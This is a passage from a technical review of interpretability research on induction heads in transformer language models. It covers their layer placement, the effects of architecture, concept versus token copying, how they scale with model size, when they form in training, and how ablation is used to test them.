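The better measure depends on the question. Layer number is the right measure for testing whether induction heads form as early as they can, because the layers below a head limit the computation that can feed it, and the two-step circuit needs the same minimum number of layers however deep the model is. But layer number alone doesn't show how many later layers can use a head's output. After layer 5, Pythia-160M has six layers left and Pythia-2.8B has 26.

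Differences in layer numbering can add a small error to relative depth. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, numbers layers from 1 and uses layer 0 for the model's input. Mixing this system with one that numbers the first layer 0 would shift every relative depth by 0.08 in a 12-layer model and 0.03 in a 32-layer one. A shift of 0.08 is as large as the gap between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small in the table.

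### What constrains placement

An induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head that supplies the information it matches on. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) observed this order in a two-layer model trained on a simple matching task. At about step 200 of training, the loss dropped as the heads in layer 0 became previous-token heads and those in layer 1 became induction heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines the same arrangement in higher layers of GPT-2 Small, where previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of induction head 5.5.

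This rule sets only a minimum. The previous-token head's output stays in the residual stream, so one or more induction heads in any later layers can use it. Wang's main measurement suggests that reading across many layers is common. For every pair of heads in GPT-2 Small, Wang compared the directions the earlier head writes to with those the later head reads from, and counted the pair as linked if the directions overlapped far more than expected by chance. The share of linked pairs was 6.4% for heads one layer apart, 5.6% for heads four layers apart and 13.9% for heads ten layers apart. These figures come from the weights alone, so they show which connections are possible, not which ones the model uses.

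In GPT-2 Small, the minimum doesn't seem to explain where the induction heads are. Head 2.2 is also a strong previous-token head, so induction heads could form from layer 3, yet none of the top five is below layer 5. They don't depend on head 4.11 alone either. When Wang replaced that head's output with an average, the model lost only 1.9% of the benefit it gets from a repeated block, so other components must be able to supply much of the same information. Pythia-2.8B comes closer to the minimum. One of its top heads is in layer 3, so the components that feed it must be in layers 0 to 2.

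An induction head can be in the last layer, where its output goes straight to the logits, but then no later layer can correct or build on that output. In GPT-2 Small, for example, suppression head 10.7 lowers predictions that earlier heads have made, which it couldn't do if those heads were in layer 11. This is a plausible reason for induction heads to be in the middle of a deep model, but it doesn't explain why they are at half the depth in one family and a sixth in another.

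### How architecture can shift placement

The best-controlled evidence comes from comparing models whose layers were built in different ways. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model. The second started with four layers and repeatedly gained copies of its four middle layers until it had 36. The third had ten ordinary layers, then a block of eight layers applied twice, then ten more ordinary layers.

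When a four-layer model grows to eight by duplicating all its layers, the heads are copied too. A head in layer 2 gets a copy in layer 6, and training then changes the two separately. Kapl and colleagues traced the strong induction heads of the finished model back through training and found that most came from heads that were already strong at an early stage. As a result, high scores recur at intervals through the layers. The data and its order were the same, so this measured pattern is an effect of how the model was built.

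The looped model shows a similar repeated pattern, but relative depth is ambiguous because its shared block runs twice, as layers 10 to 17 and as layers 18 to 25. A head in the block's third layer operates at both layer 12 and layer 20, or relative depths of 0.33 and 0.56, so a survey could count it as one head or two.

**Short attention windows.** GPT-Neo's layers alternate between unrestricted attention and attention limited to the last 256 tokens, starting with an unrestricted layer. One would expect more induction heads in the unrestricted layers, where they can attend to any earlier match.

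The table fits this expectation. All five of GPT-Neo-125M's top heads are in even-numbered layers, which are the unrestricted ones, and so is the head that Lieberum found in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The test can't have caused this pattern, because the target in Wang's sequences is 127 tokens back, well inside the window, so a head in a restricted layer could have scored just as high. But the six heads are in only three layers, which is too few to rule out coincidence.

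Gemma 2 doesn't show the same preference. It also alternates between the two kinds of layer, but with a much wider window of 4,096 tokens (*Gemma 2*, 2024). Of the four heads listed for Gemma-2-2B, two are in even layers and two in odd ones, so both kinds of layer hold induction heads. Most repetitions in ordinary text fit within a window that wide.

Gemma 3 should be a stronger test. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five restricted layers for every unrestricted one. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* reports that the 4B version has a window of 1,024 tokens and unrestricted layers at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 (5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 counting from 0). Only heads in those five layers can attend directly to a match more than 1,024 tokens back. Long-range induction heads should therefore appear at regular intervals, while short-range ones could be in any layer.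 Apparently nobody has published a layer map for Gemma 3, so this remains a prediction, and a test with short copies couldn't check it.

Newer Llama models and the Qwen models use grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares keys and values. If a shared key contains the identity of the previous token, every query head in the group can use it, so one would expect induction heads to cluster within groups.

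In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the listed induction heads that are in the same layer also share the same set of keys. Each layer has 14 query heads, with heads 0 to 6 sharing one set of keys and heads 7 to 13 sharing the other. The listed induction heads are 8, 9 and 12 in layer 9; 9, 11, 12 and 13 in layer 11; and 1 and 6 in layer 16. If the heads were scattered at random within their layers, this grouping would happen about 0.6% of the time. This is only one small model, though, and the clustering doesn't determine which layer the group will be in.

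Evidence that sharing keys and values affects depth is weaker. Venkatesh contrasts the band of high scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B with the more scattered scores in Pythia, where every head has its own keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models also lost 80% of their test performance after two to six heads were removed, while the same loss took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B. But the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of sharing. Llama 2 and Llama 3 aren't a matched pair either, since Llama 3 was trained on far more text.

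Multi-head latent attention is a more extreme form of sharing. *Through the Bottleneck* found all five induction heads of its model in layer 12, with the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. It suggests that compressing the keys and values makes it efficient for induction heads to share a layer. This explanation is a guess, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads concentrated in a single layer in small models without compression.

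In GPT-2, each layer's MLP runs after its attention heads and can process their output within the same layer. In Pythia, the two run in parallel, so an MLP can't read a head's output until the next layer. The direct route from a previous-token head to an induction head is the same length in both designs, but a route that passes through an MLP takes one more layer in Pythia.

Such routes exist. For each induction head in GPT-2 Small, Wang took the 200 neurons whose output best matches what the head reads, and found that between 76 and 142 of them are in layer 4, directly after previous-token head 4.11. The median layer for induction heads is 5 in Pythia-160M and 6 in GPT-2 Small, although these routes might lead one to expect Pythia's to be in slightly later layers. Either the indirect route matters little or some other difference between the families outweighs its effect.

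Head numbers are arbitrary in most models, but in BLOOM they help determine which heads within a layer can do induction. BLOOM lowers each raw attention score by a penalty that grows with distance, at a rate fixed by the head's number. At a distance of 50 tokens, the penalty is about 35 for head 0, which leaves almost no attention for a match, but only 0.3 for head 14. Heads are numbered from 0 to 15, and all ten of the listed induction heads are numbered 10 to 14.

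Xu's GPT-2-style model has the same shape as GPT-2 Small, but its induction heads are one or two layers deeper, so their depth clearly depends on more than architecture. Xu also used a different test, which may account for part of the gap.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

All the maps so far show heads that find an exact match for one token. Feucht and colleagues identified heads that copy whole words, and these tend to be in different layers. The four models they studied each have 32 layers, with 32 heads per layer.

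Their token-copying score measures a head's effect on the next token. The score for copying words, which they call concept copying, looks one token further ahead. Suppose the tokenizer splits *waxwing* into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by *waxwing*, then the same random tokens again, and finally *w*. Feucht and colleagues take a head's output at the last random token, just before the second *w*, and insert it at the same place in a prompt whose first half has been replaced. They then measure the probability of *ax* one position later:

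$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\bigl(P_{\text{with } h \text{ inserted}}(c_2) - P(c_2)\bigr).$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other multi-token phrases, and $c_2$ is the second token of each. A head that carries only *w* can't help predict *ax*, so a high score suggests that the head carries the whole word. A high score could also mean that the head copies several tokens in a row regardless of meaning. To check, Feucht and colleagues repeated the measurement with random tokens in place of the word. The largest effects were at most a third as large in every model.

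The attention patterns support this account. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy *windowpane*, the token heads attend to the next token, *window*, and the concept heads attend to the word's last token, *ane*. Across all heads in that model, attention to the last token of a word correlates with the concept-copying score at 0.44. Some heads do both. For example, head 11.2 has the third-highest token-copying score but also attends to the ends of words.

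Among the top 16 heads of each kind, the concept heads are mostly in the early-middle and middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. Llama-2-7b's strongest concept head by far is 14.1, at a relative depth of 0.44. In OLMo-2-7b, the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and the leading token heads include 9.2, 18.10 and 21.8.

The concept score may account for part of this difference. Feucht and colleagues insert the head's output at one position and measure its effect at the next, so an attention head in a later layer has to carry the information across. A head in the last layer would score zero whatever it copied, and a head near the end has few later layers that could carry its output. The token score doesn't have this bias against late layers, because the insertion and the measurement are at the same position. Mapping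 heads by their attention to the ends of words would compare layers more fairly.

The removal experiments give better evidence that the two kinds of head have different functions. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with the last item missing. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. One version used nonsense strings of random tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their average outputs on ordinary text and measured how often the model still predicted the first token of the missing item correctly.

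| Task in Llama-2-7b | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense strings | fails | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | large drop |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Models can still copy English words after either kind of head is removed, because the other kind can copy them too. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat a sentence exactly but evidently kept its meaning, paraphrasing "in many cases" as "many times". Llama-3-8b evidently did the same with code, rewriting a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

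Concept heads seem to carry information that isn't specific to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for *child* into Italian, and inserted them into a translation from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for *child*. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

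The two kinds of head are less clearly separated in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused because Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models. The difference between the two kinds of head also shrinks when every word is a single token.

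A survey that uses only random tokens can't detect concept copying, because its input contains no words to copy, so it will miss most concept heads. Head 13.23 of Llama-2-7b is a strong concept head, and concept heads like it put at most about 0.20 of their attention on the next random token, below the usual cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.4. The survey therefore counts heads that copy verbatim, and its layer map may leave out a group of heads near the middle of the model.

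Omitting a concept test probably matters less for Pythia, where the two functions overlap, than for Llama. This is awkward for the literature because surveys use Pythia most. Adding the test would take little extra compute, since it can use the same run of the model. A researcher can put multi-token words into the repeated sequence and record each head's attention to both the first and last tokens of each word.

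## How the number of induction heads changes with model size and training

A larger model could have more induction heads, a larger share of heads that are induction heads, or a higher score for its strongest induction head. One of these measures can increase while another decreases.

Published evidence suggests that as models get larger, the number of induction heads rises roughly with the total number of heads, their share of all heads stays flat or falls slightly, and the highest induction score shows no steady trend. These findings come from only a few models, and nobody seems to have counted induction heads across a whole model family with one test and one threshold.

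### Parameters and heads

Parameters and heads grow at different rates. Take a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of width $d$, and heads of width $d_h$. The heads in a layer usually span the full width between them, so there are $d/d_h$ of them. Each layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, of which $4d^2$ are in the attention heads and $8d^2$ in the MLP. Leaving out the embeddings, the totals are

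$$\text{heads} = \frac{L\,d}{d_h}, \qquad \text{parameters} \approx 12\,L\,d^2.$$

Doubling both $d$ and $d_h$ quadruples the parameters and leaves the number of heads unchanged. A model with fewer layers and wider heads can have more parameters but fewer heads, as happens in Pythia. The layer and head numbers in the table come from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, the counts from Xu and the top attention scores from Venkatesh. A blank cell means these studies give no figure.

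| Model | Layers | Total heads | Head width | Heads with selectivity of 50 or more | Share | Top attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 48 | 64 | | | |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 144 | 64 | | | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 384 | 64 | 11 | 2.9% | |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 128 | 256 | 3 | 2.3% | |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 384 | 128 | | | 0.88 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | | | |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | | | 0.77 |

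Pythia 1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia 410M but only a third of the heads, and it has 3 induction heads instead of 11. If 2.9% of its 128 heads were induction heads, as in Pythia 410M, it would have 3.7, so the lower count is about what one would expect from the number of heads alone. Plotting the count against parameters would make induction heads look rarer in larger models.

Two pairs of Pythia models avoid this problem. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 384 heads, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 1,024 heads. The models in each pair differ only in width, so a difference in the count is also a difference in the share. These pairs would be the best test of whether bigger models have a larger share of induction heads, but apparently no published count covers both models in either pair.

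In other model families too, the number of attention heads can grow little or not at all as models get larger. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each have 336 query heads. In the main series of models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the model with 2.7 billion parameters has 1,152 heads, and the largest, with 13 billion, has only 1,600 because its heads are twice as wide.

### Count, share and strength in the published data

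Xu concludes that the number of induction heads stays between 3 and 11 and grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The data support this only weakly. Only two of the models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, share both their design and their training data, and between them the count changes slightly more than the total does (by a factor of 3.7, compared with 3). None of Xu's models has more than 384 heads, although slower growth would be easiest to see in models with a thousand or more.

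Xu also reports that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. This figure covers every kind of specialised head, not only induction heads. The share of heads that score above the noise floor for induction is close to this range in Pythia 160M and 410M, but not in the models with a billion active parameters. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of similar family and scale, and finds that the percentage varies with how many heads use the first token as an attention sink rather than with model size.

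*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* provides better, though indirect, evidence on the count from 12 models with between 48 and 1,200 heads each. As models grow, the average score of the top 2% of heads falls only a little. Suppose a model with 144 heads has five that score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. Its top 2% is three heads, averaging 0.9. If a model with 1,024 heads also had just five strong ones, its top 2% would be 20 heads averaging 0.26. The real decline was much smaller, so larger models must have more strong induction heads. The slight fall suggests that their number grows a little more slowly than the total number of heads. These conclusions are inferred from average scores rather than from a direct count.

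Another way to count is by how many heads must be removed to destroy 80% of a model's performance on repeated tokens. Venkatesh found that this number rose by about a quarter from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, while its share of all heads fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. In Qwen2.5, the number was two at 0.5 billion parameters and six at both 1.5 and 7 billion. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models have the same total number of query heads, and the largest has more than twice as many. Neither family has enough sizes to show a trend, but these results fit a count that rises more slowly than the total number of heads.

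The top score is hard to interpret because a model with more heads has more chances to produce a high one. If every head independently had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.9, a model with 48 heads would have a 38% chance of containing at least one such head, and a model with 1,024 heads would almost certainly contain one. Heads in a trained model aren't independent, but a slightly higher top score in larger models could still come from the number of heads alone.

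Even that rise isn't consistent. In both Pythia and Qwen2.5, the middle-sized model Venkatesh tested has the highest top attention score. One head per model is too little evidence to tell a real peak from chance differences between training runs.

### When induction heads form

The number of induction heads also changes during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Their small models had one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer, and some had MLPs. The models in their main series had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. At each saved snapshot, they measured every head's prefix-matching, copying and previous-token scores.

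In every model with more than one layer, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly early in training. Olsson and colleagues put this rise at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general, and at 1 to 3 billion in their small models. The models also got better at using context in the same window. The 500th token of a text is easier to predict than the 50th, and the difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. It then stayed near 0.4 at every model size, including in a two-layer model with 24 heads and a 40-layer model with 1,600, so measuring it can't replace counting induction heads.

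The evidence is weaker for the large models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model, about one every 50 million tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each model in the main series, at step counts that doubled each time. For most of that series, the snapshots nearest the window are at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so a gradual change between them would look abrupt. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads only in the small models, and they trained each model once.

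The timing of the abrupt rise in the two largest models is harder to compare with the rest because their number of tokens per step increased after 2.15 billion tokens, shortly before the window begins. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay that could explain the rise, but they don't discuss the increase in tokens per step in that context. That increase can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller models went through the same transition without it.

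The earlier window for small models is not evidence that size affects timing, because the main series includes a six-layer model with the same width and number of heads per layer as the six-layer small model with MLPs. If these two models really formed induction heads at different times, something other than size must be the cause. Possible causes include the main series' improved dataset and its use of some heads that could attend only to nearby tokens.

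Architecture can also shift the timing when model size is nearly constant. Olsson and colleagues compared an ordinary two-layer model with one that used smeared keys, where each key has access to the preceding token. They found that the improvement from context came earlier in the model with smeared keys.

Pythia allows a cleaner comparison because every model trained on the same dataset for 300 billion tokens, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* used 154 checkpoints per model, mainly for sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, it searched for a small circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, such as picking the right name in a sentence about two people. It then scored the attention heads in that circuit for induction, added up the scores and normalised the total across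 checkpoints.

In most of the models, induction appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. The normalised total shows when induction develops in a circuit, but not the number of heads, because one strong head and several weaker ones can produce the same curve. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* scored all the heads in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 in all of them. That is about 2.1 billion tokens, so the two studies found similar timing.

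The agreement between sizes is only approximate, because Pythia's checkpoints near this point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 (1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). A large model could form its induction heads several hundred steps before a small one, and both would appear to form them at the same checkpoint.

Circuits get larger with model size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses*, the correlation between model size and the average number of heads and MLPs in a circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. But these circuits contain many components besides induction heads, and larger models have more components overall, so the correlation is weak evidence about the number of induction heads and no evidence about their share.

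### Batch size, context length and repetition

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, directly tested what determines when induction heads emerge. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each weight update) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

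For each checkpoint, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the model. They then fitted three connected straight lines to this score over training, one for the flat start, one for the steep rise and one for the plateau. They treated the point where the first two lines meet as the moment of formation. This method dates the first strong head but doesn't show how many others follow.

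The table gives results averaged over three training runs at each setting. Every run used the two-layer model with 50 million parameters, so none of the differences come from model size.

| Batch size | Context size | Tokens per update | Updates before formation | Tokens before formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | about 20,000 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 | about 6,700 | 28 million |
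| 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | about 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 | about 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 131,072 | about 970 | 130 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 524,288 | about 810 | 430 million |

Induction heads take 20 times as many tokens to form in the last row as in the first, but only a twenty-fifth as many updates. The range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore isn't a general property of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, repeats this range but rightly attributes it to the models Olsson and colleagues studied.

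This matters because developers often train larger models with larger batches. Suppose a small model trains with a batch size of 128 and a large one with 512, both with a context of 1,024 tokens. Going by the table, the large model would need more than three times as many tokens but slightly fewer updates to form its first strong induction head, even if size had no effect. Larger size would therefore seem to delay the head if training were measured in tokens, and to speed it up slightly if training were measured in updates.

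Aoyama and colleagues then fitted an equation to 35 models, with $U$ as the number of updates before formation, $B$ as the batch size and $C$ as the context size:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For Pythia, where $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, $U$ is about 390 updates, and multiplying $U$ by $B$ and $C$ gives about 0.8 billion tokens. This is earlier than the step 1,000 that other researchers report, perhaps partly because Aoyama and colleagues date formation from when scores start to rise rather than when they are already high.

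Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this figure overstates the equation's accuracy. Both counts include the number of tokens per update, which varies enormously between the models, so they would correlate even if the equation predicted updates poorly. A fairer test is to fit the equation to 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the equation still did well, explaining 77% to 93% of the variance.

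When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the equation, its exponent was −0.0027, with a p-value of 0.966. This estimate implies that a model ten times as large would need 0.6% fewer updates to form induction heads. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a tenfold increase in size could require between 26% fewer updates and 33% more. Over the whole range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the interval allows for roughly half as many updates or nearly twice as many. That is too much uncertainty to call the timing "agnostic to model size", as the paper does, but the data do show that size matters much less than batch and context size. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models, so for large models the result also depends on a single family with widely spaced checkpoints.

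The equation may not hold for very large batches or contexts either. In the table, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduces the number of updates by only 16%, whereas the equation predicts 40%. Doubling the context size from 1,024 to 2,048 reduces the number of updates by 11% instead of the predicted 35%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that very long contexts might even delay formation, because the head has to find the match among more tokens. They cite an experiment by Zucchet and colleagues in which longer contexts delayed learning on a recall task.

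*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason why size has so little effect on timing. It uses 19 quantities to describe how a small two-layer transformer trains on an artificial task. Three of them together make up an induction head, which still formed, slightly faster, when the other 16 were removed. Nobody has shown that the circuit develops this independently in language models, but if it does, adding parameters elsewhere wouldn't speed it up.

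The amount of repetition in the training data mainly affects how strong the induction heads become. Longer sequences contain more repeated pairs of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues separated the effects of length and repetition. They kept the batch and context size constant and changed the proportion of training sequences with a repeated pair. With more repetition, the best head's score rose more steeply and ended higher, but repetition had no significant effect on when the rise began.

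They also trained 60 models on artificial text with controlled amounts of repetition, which they described with two numbers. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In *A B C D E F A B E F*, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four (the second *A* and the second *E*) are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

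Induction heads failed to form when either number was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The fitted boundary is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.5, for instance, the reliability has to be above about 0.2. This makes sense, since copying the earlier continuation helps only if that continuation tends to recur.

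A difference between model families that looks like an effect of size can therefore be an effect of data. Aoyama and colleagues measured both numbers in four common training datasets. The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, was the most repetitive, ahead of Dolma, FineWeb and CC-100. Xu's smallest model in the count comparison was trained on FineWeb, so it had less repetition from which to form induction heads than Pythia did.

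Batch size can affect how strong induction heads are as well as when they form. After a billion tokens, the models trained with larger batches had weaker induction heads. But with a context of 1,024 tokens, a billion tokens is about 244,000 updates at a batch size of 4 and only about 1,900 at a batch size of 512. The models with large batches may have needed more updates to develop equally strong induction heads.

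### Changes after formation

Induction heads can weaken or change function later in training. In the Pythia models, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found that the average score of the top induction heads rises sharply, then levels off or declines slightly. Many heads that become function-vector heads start out with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. From about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens), their induction scores fall as their function-vector scores rise. The study found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

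A count of induction heads in a Pythia model after 5 billion training tokens could therefore include heads that a count after 300 billion would exclude. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models on a billion tokens, so the final scores for those models come from before any such decline.

Individual heads can also swap roles while the model's performance stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked such changes in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 started moving names to the output after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as days of the week, and head 11.0 took over. These are not induction heads, but similar swaps among induction heads could change which heads are counted without changing the total. The circuits in larger models were generally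 more stable.

Models of different sizes aren't fully comparable even when trained on the same number of tokens, because smaller models get more tokens per parameter. With 300 billion tokens, Pythia 70M was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and Pythia 6.9B on 43. This probably has little effect on when induction heads form, since that depends mostly on the number of training updates. It could matter more for the slow decline afterwards, if small models get further through it on the same data. Nobody seems to have tested this by counting induction heads at equal tokens per parameter.

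### Comparisons that isolate size

The table lists the main comparisons across sizes, along with what each one holds constant.

| Comparison | Held constant | Also changes with size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | data, width, heads per layer, training schedule | depth | scores of all heads over training |
| Main series of Olsson and colleagues | data, and tokens per step up to 2.15 billion tokens | depth, width, number of heads, later tokens per step | scores of all heads over training |
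| Pythia, in *LLM Circuit Analyses*, and *Which Attention Heads Matter* | data, total tokens, batch size, context size | depth, number and width of heads | timing and strength |
| GPT-2-style models of Aoyama and colleagues | data, total tokens | depth, number of heads | timing and strength of the best head |
| Xu's five models | the test and the threshold | data, architecture, training | counts |

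Aoyama and colleagues also account for batch and context size in their equation. The controlled comparisons thus concern timing and strength, while most of the counts come from models that differ in several ways at once. Xu's count for Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B is the exception, since these models share their data and training setup. However, two models can't establish a trend, and the result would change with the threshold.

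No one appears to have fitted a scaling relation for the number or share of induction heads. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts when the first strong head appears, not how many there are. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) fits a power law in model size, $E(N) = aN^b$, but $E$ measures behaviour, namely how much a model favours a token merely because that token appeared in the context.

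Larger Pythia models copy more from random context but less from false statements. Between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, a distracting token's advantage rose from 1.68 to 2.78 logits when the context was random, and fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when it was a false statement. These changes can't be converted into a number of induction heads, because a few strong heads could produce as much copying as many weak ones, and other heads can suppress it.

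## Whether high-scoring heads matter when they are removed

A high induction score describes how a head behaves on a test input, but it doesn't show that the model needs the head. To find out, researchers remove (ablate) the high-scoring heads and measure how much worse the model performs.

Removing high-scoring induction heads reliably damages copying, as Venkatesh showed in experiments on repeated tokens. Researchers disagree about how much it damages few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve a new case with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying. Two later studies removed induction heads from a range of models, measured few-shot accuracy, and came to opposite conclusions. Most of that disagreement seems to come from the choice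 of tasks, since induction heads matter much more when the model can copy the answer from the prompt than when it has to produce a word that isn't there.

### How researchers remove a head

The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces a head's output with zeros. But later layers may rely on the head's average output even when the head is doing nothing specific to the text. Suppose one number in the output is usually about 5 and varies between 4 and 6. Setting it to 0 moves it far outside that range, so the model may fail because it receives a value that never occurred in training, not because it lost information.

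Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its average over a set of texts, which would be 5 in the example. The result depends on which texts the researcher uses. Crosbie and Shutova used 500 samples of ordinary English, each 3,000 tokens long. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* used few-shot prompts, and averaging over those can preserve features the prompts share, such as their format. That study got similar results when it replaced the output with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head, so its findings probably don't depend on the choice of replacement.

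A researcher can also remove a head at every position in the text or only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, removes heads only at the last position. Previous-token heads act earlier in the text, where they mark the tokens that an induction head will later match. Removing heads at every position would disrupt that step too, and the test would not distinguish previous-token heads from induction heads.

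Removing any heads can harm a model, so the experiment needs a control with the same number of random heads removed. Crosbie and Shutova also matched the layers. If three of the induction heads they removed were in layer 24, they removed three random heads from that layer in the control. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure which layers matter.

Random controls can be noisy when the groups are small. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, removing random heads from the smallest model raised its score on a set of few-shot tasks by 17%.

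### Backup heads

Ablation can also underestimate a head's contribution, because other heads may compensate for its loss. McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads in GPT-2 Small that do most to move the correct name to the output. Some later heads that had contributed little then began to promote that name, and the suppression heads, which normally make it less likely, attended to it less.

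*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training data. It compared what a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 1.0 but the logit falls by only 0.6, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.4. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers.

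A large drop in performance is good evidence that the removed heads matter, but a small drop is weaker evidence that they don't, because other heads may compensate. Removing a group of induction heads at once helps because it also removes some of these backups.

### Scores and task importance in OPT-66B

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* compared induction scores with importance for 14 tasks, mainly question answering and commonsense reasoning. OPT-66B has 4,608 heads, too many to remove one at a time, so the study estimated the importance of each head from gradients:

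$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,A_h^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|.$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the correct answer. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, so the product roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero. Scoring every head takes only one forward and one backward pass over the data.

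In the study, zeroing the least important heads first, in steps of 10%, hardly changed average accuracy until about 70% of the heads were gone. Removing the first 20% of heads left most of the model's total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only after 40%. The least important heads therefore had low prefix-matching scores. High-scoring heads tended to be important, and somewhat more so when the prompt contained examples.

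This is fairly weak evidence that few-shot learning depends on induction heads, because the study removed the heads that seemed not to matter instead of the induction heads. About 1,400 heads remained after 70% were removed, far more than the small group with high prefix-matching scores, so the presence of an induction head among them means little.

Many of the same heads were also important when the prompt contained no examples. The importance rankings for zero and five examples correlated at 0.37, close to the 0.41 between one and five. Heads that matter with or without examples may be doing something other than in-context learning.

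### Removing the top heads from Llama 3 and InternLM2

Crosbie and Shutova directly tested whether high-scoring heads matter by removing the top 1% and top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score. This meant removing about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B.

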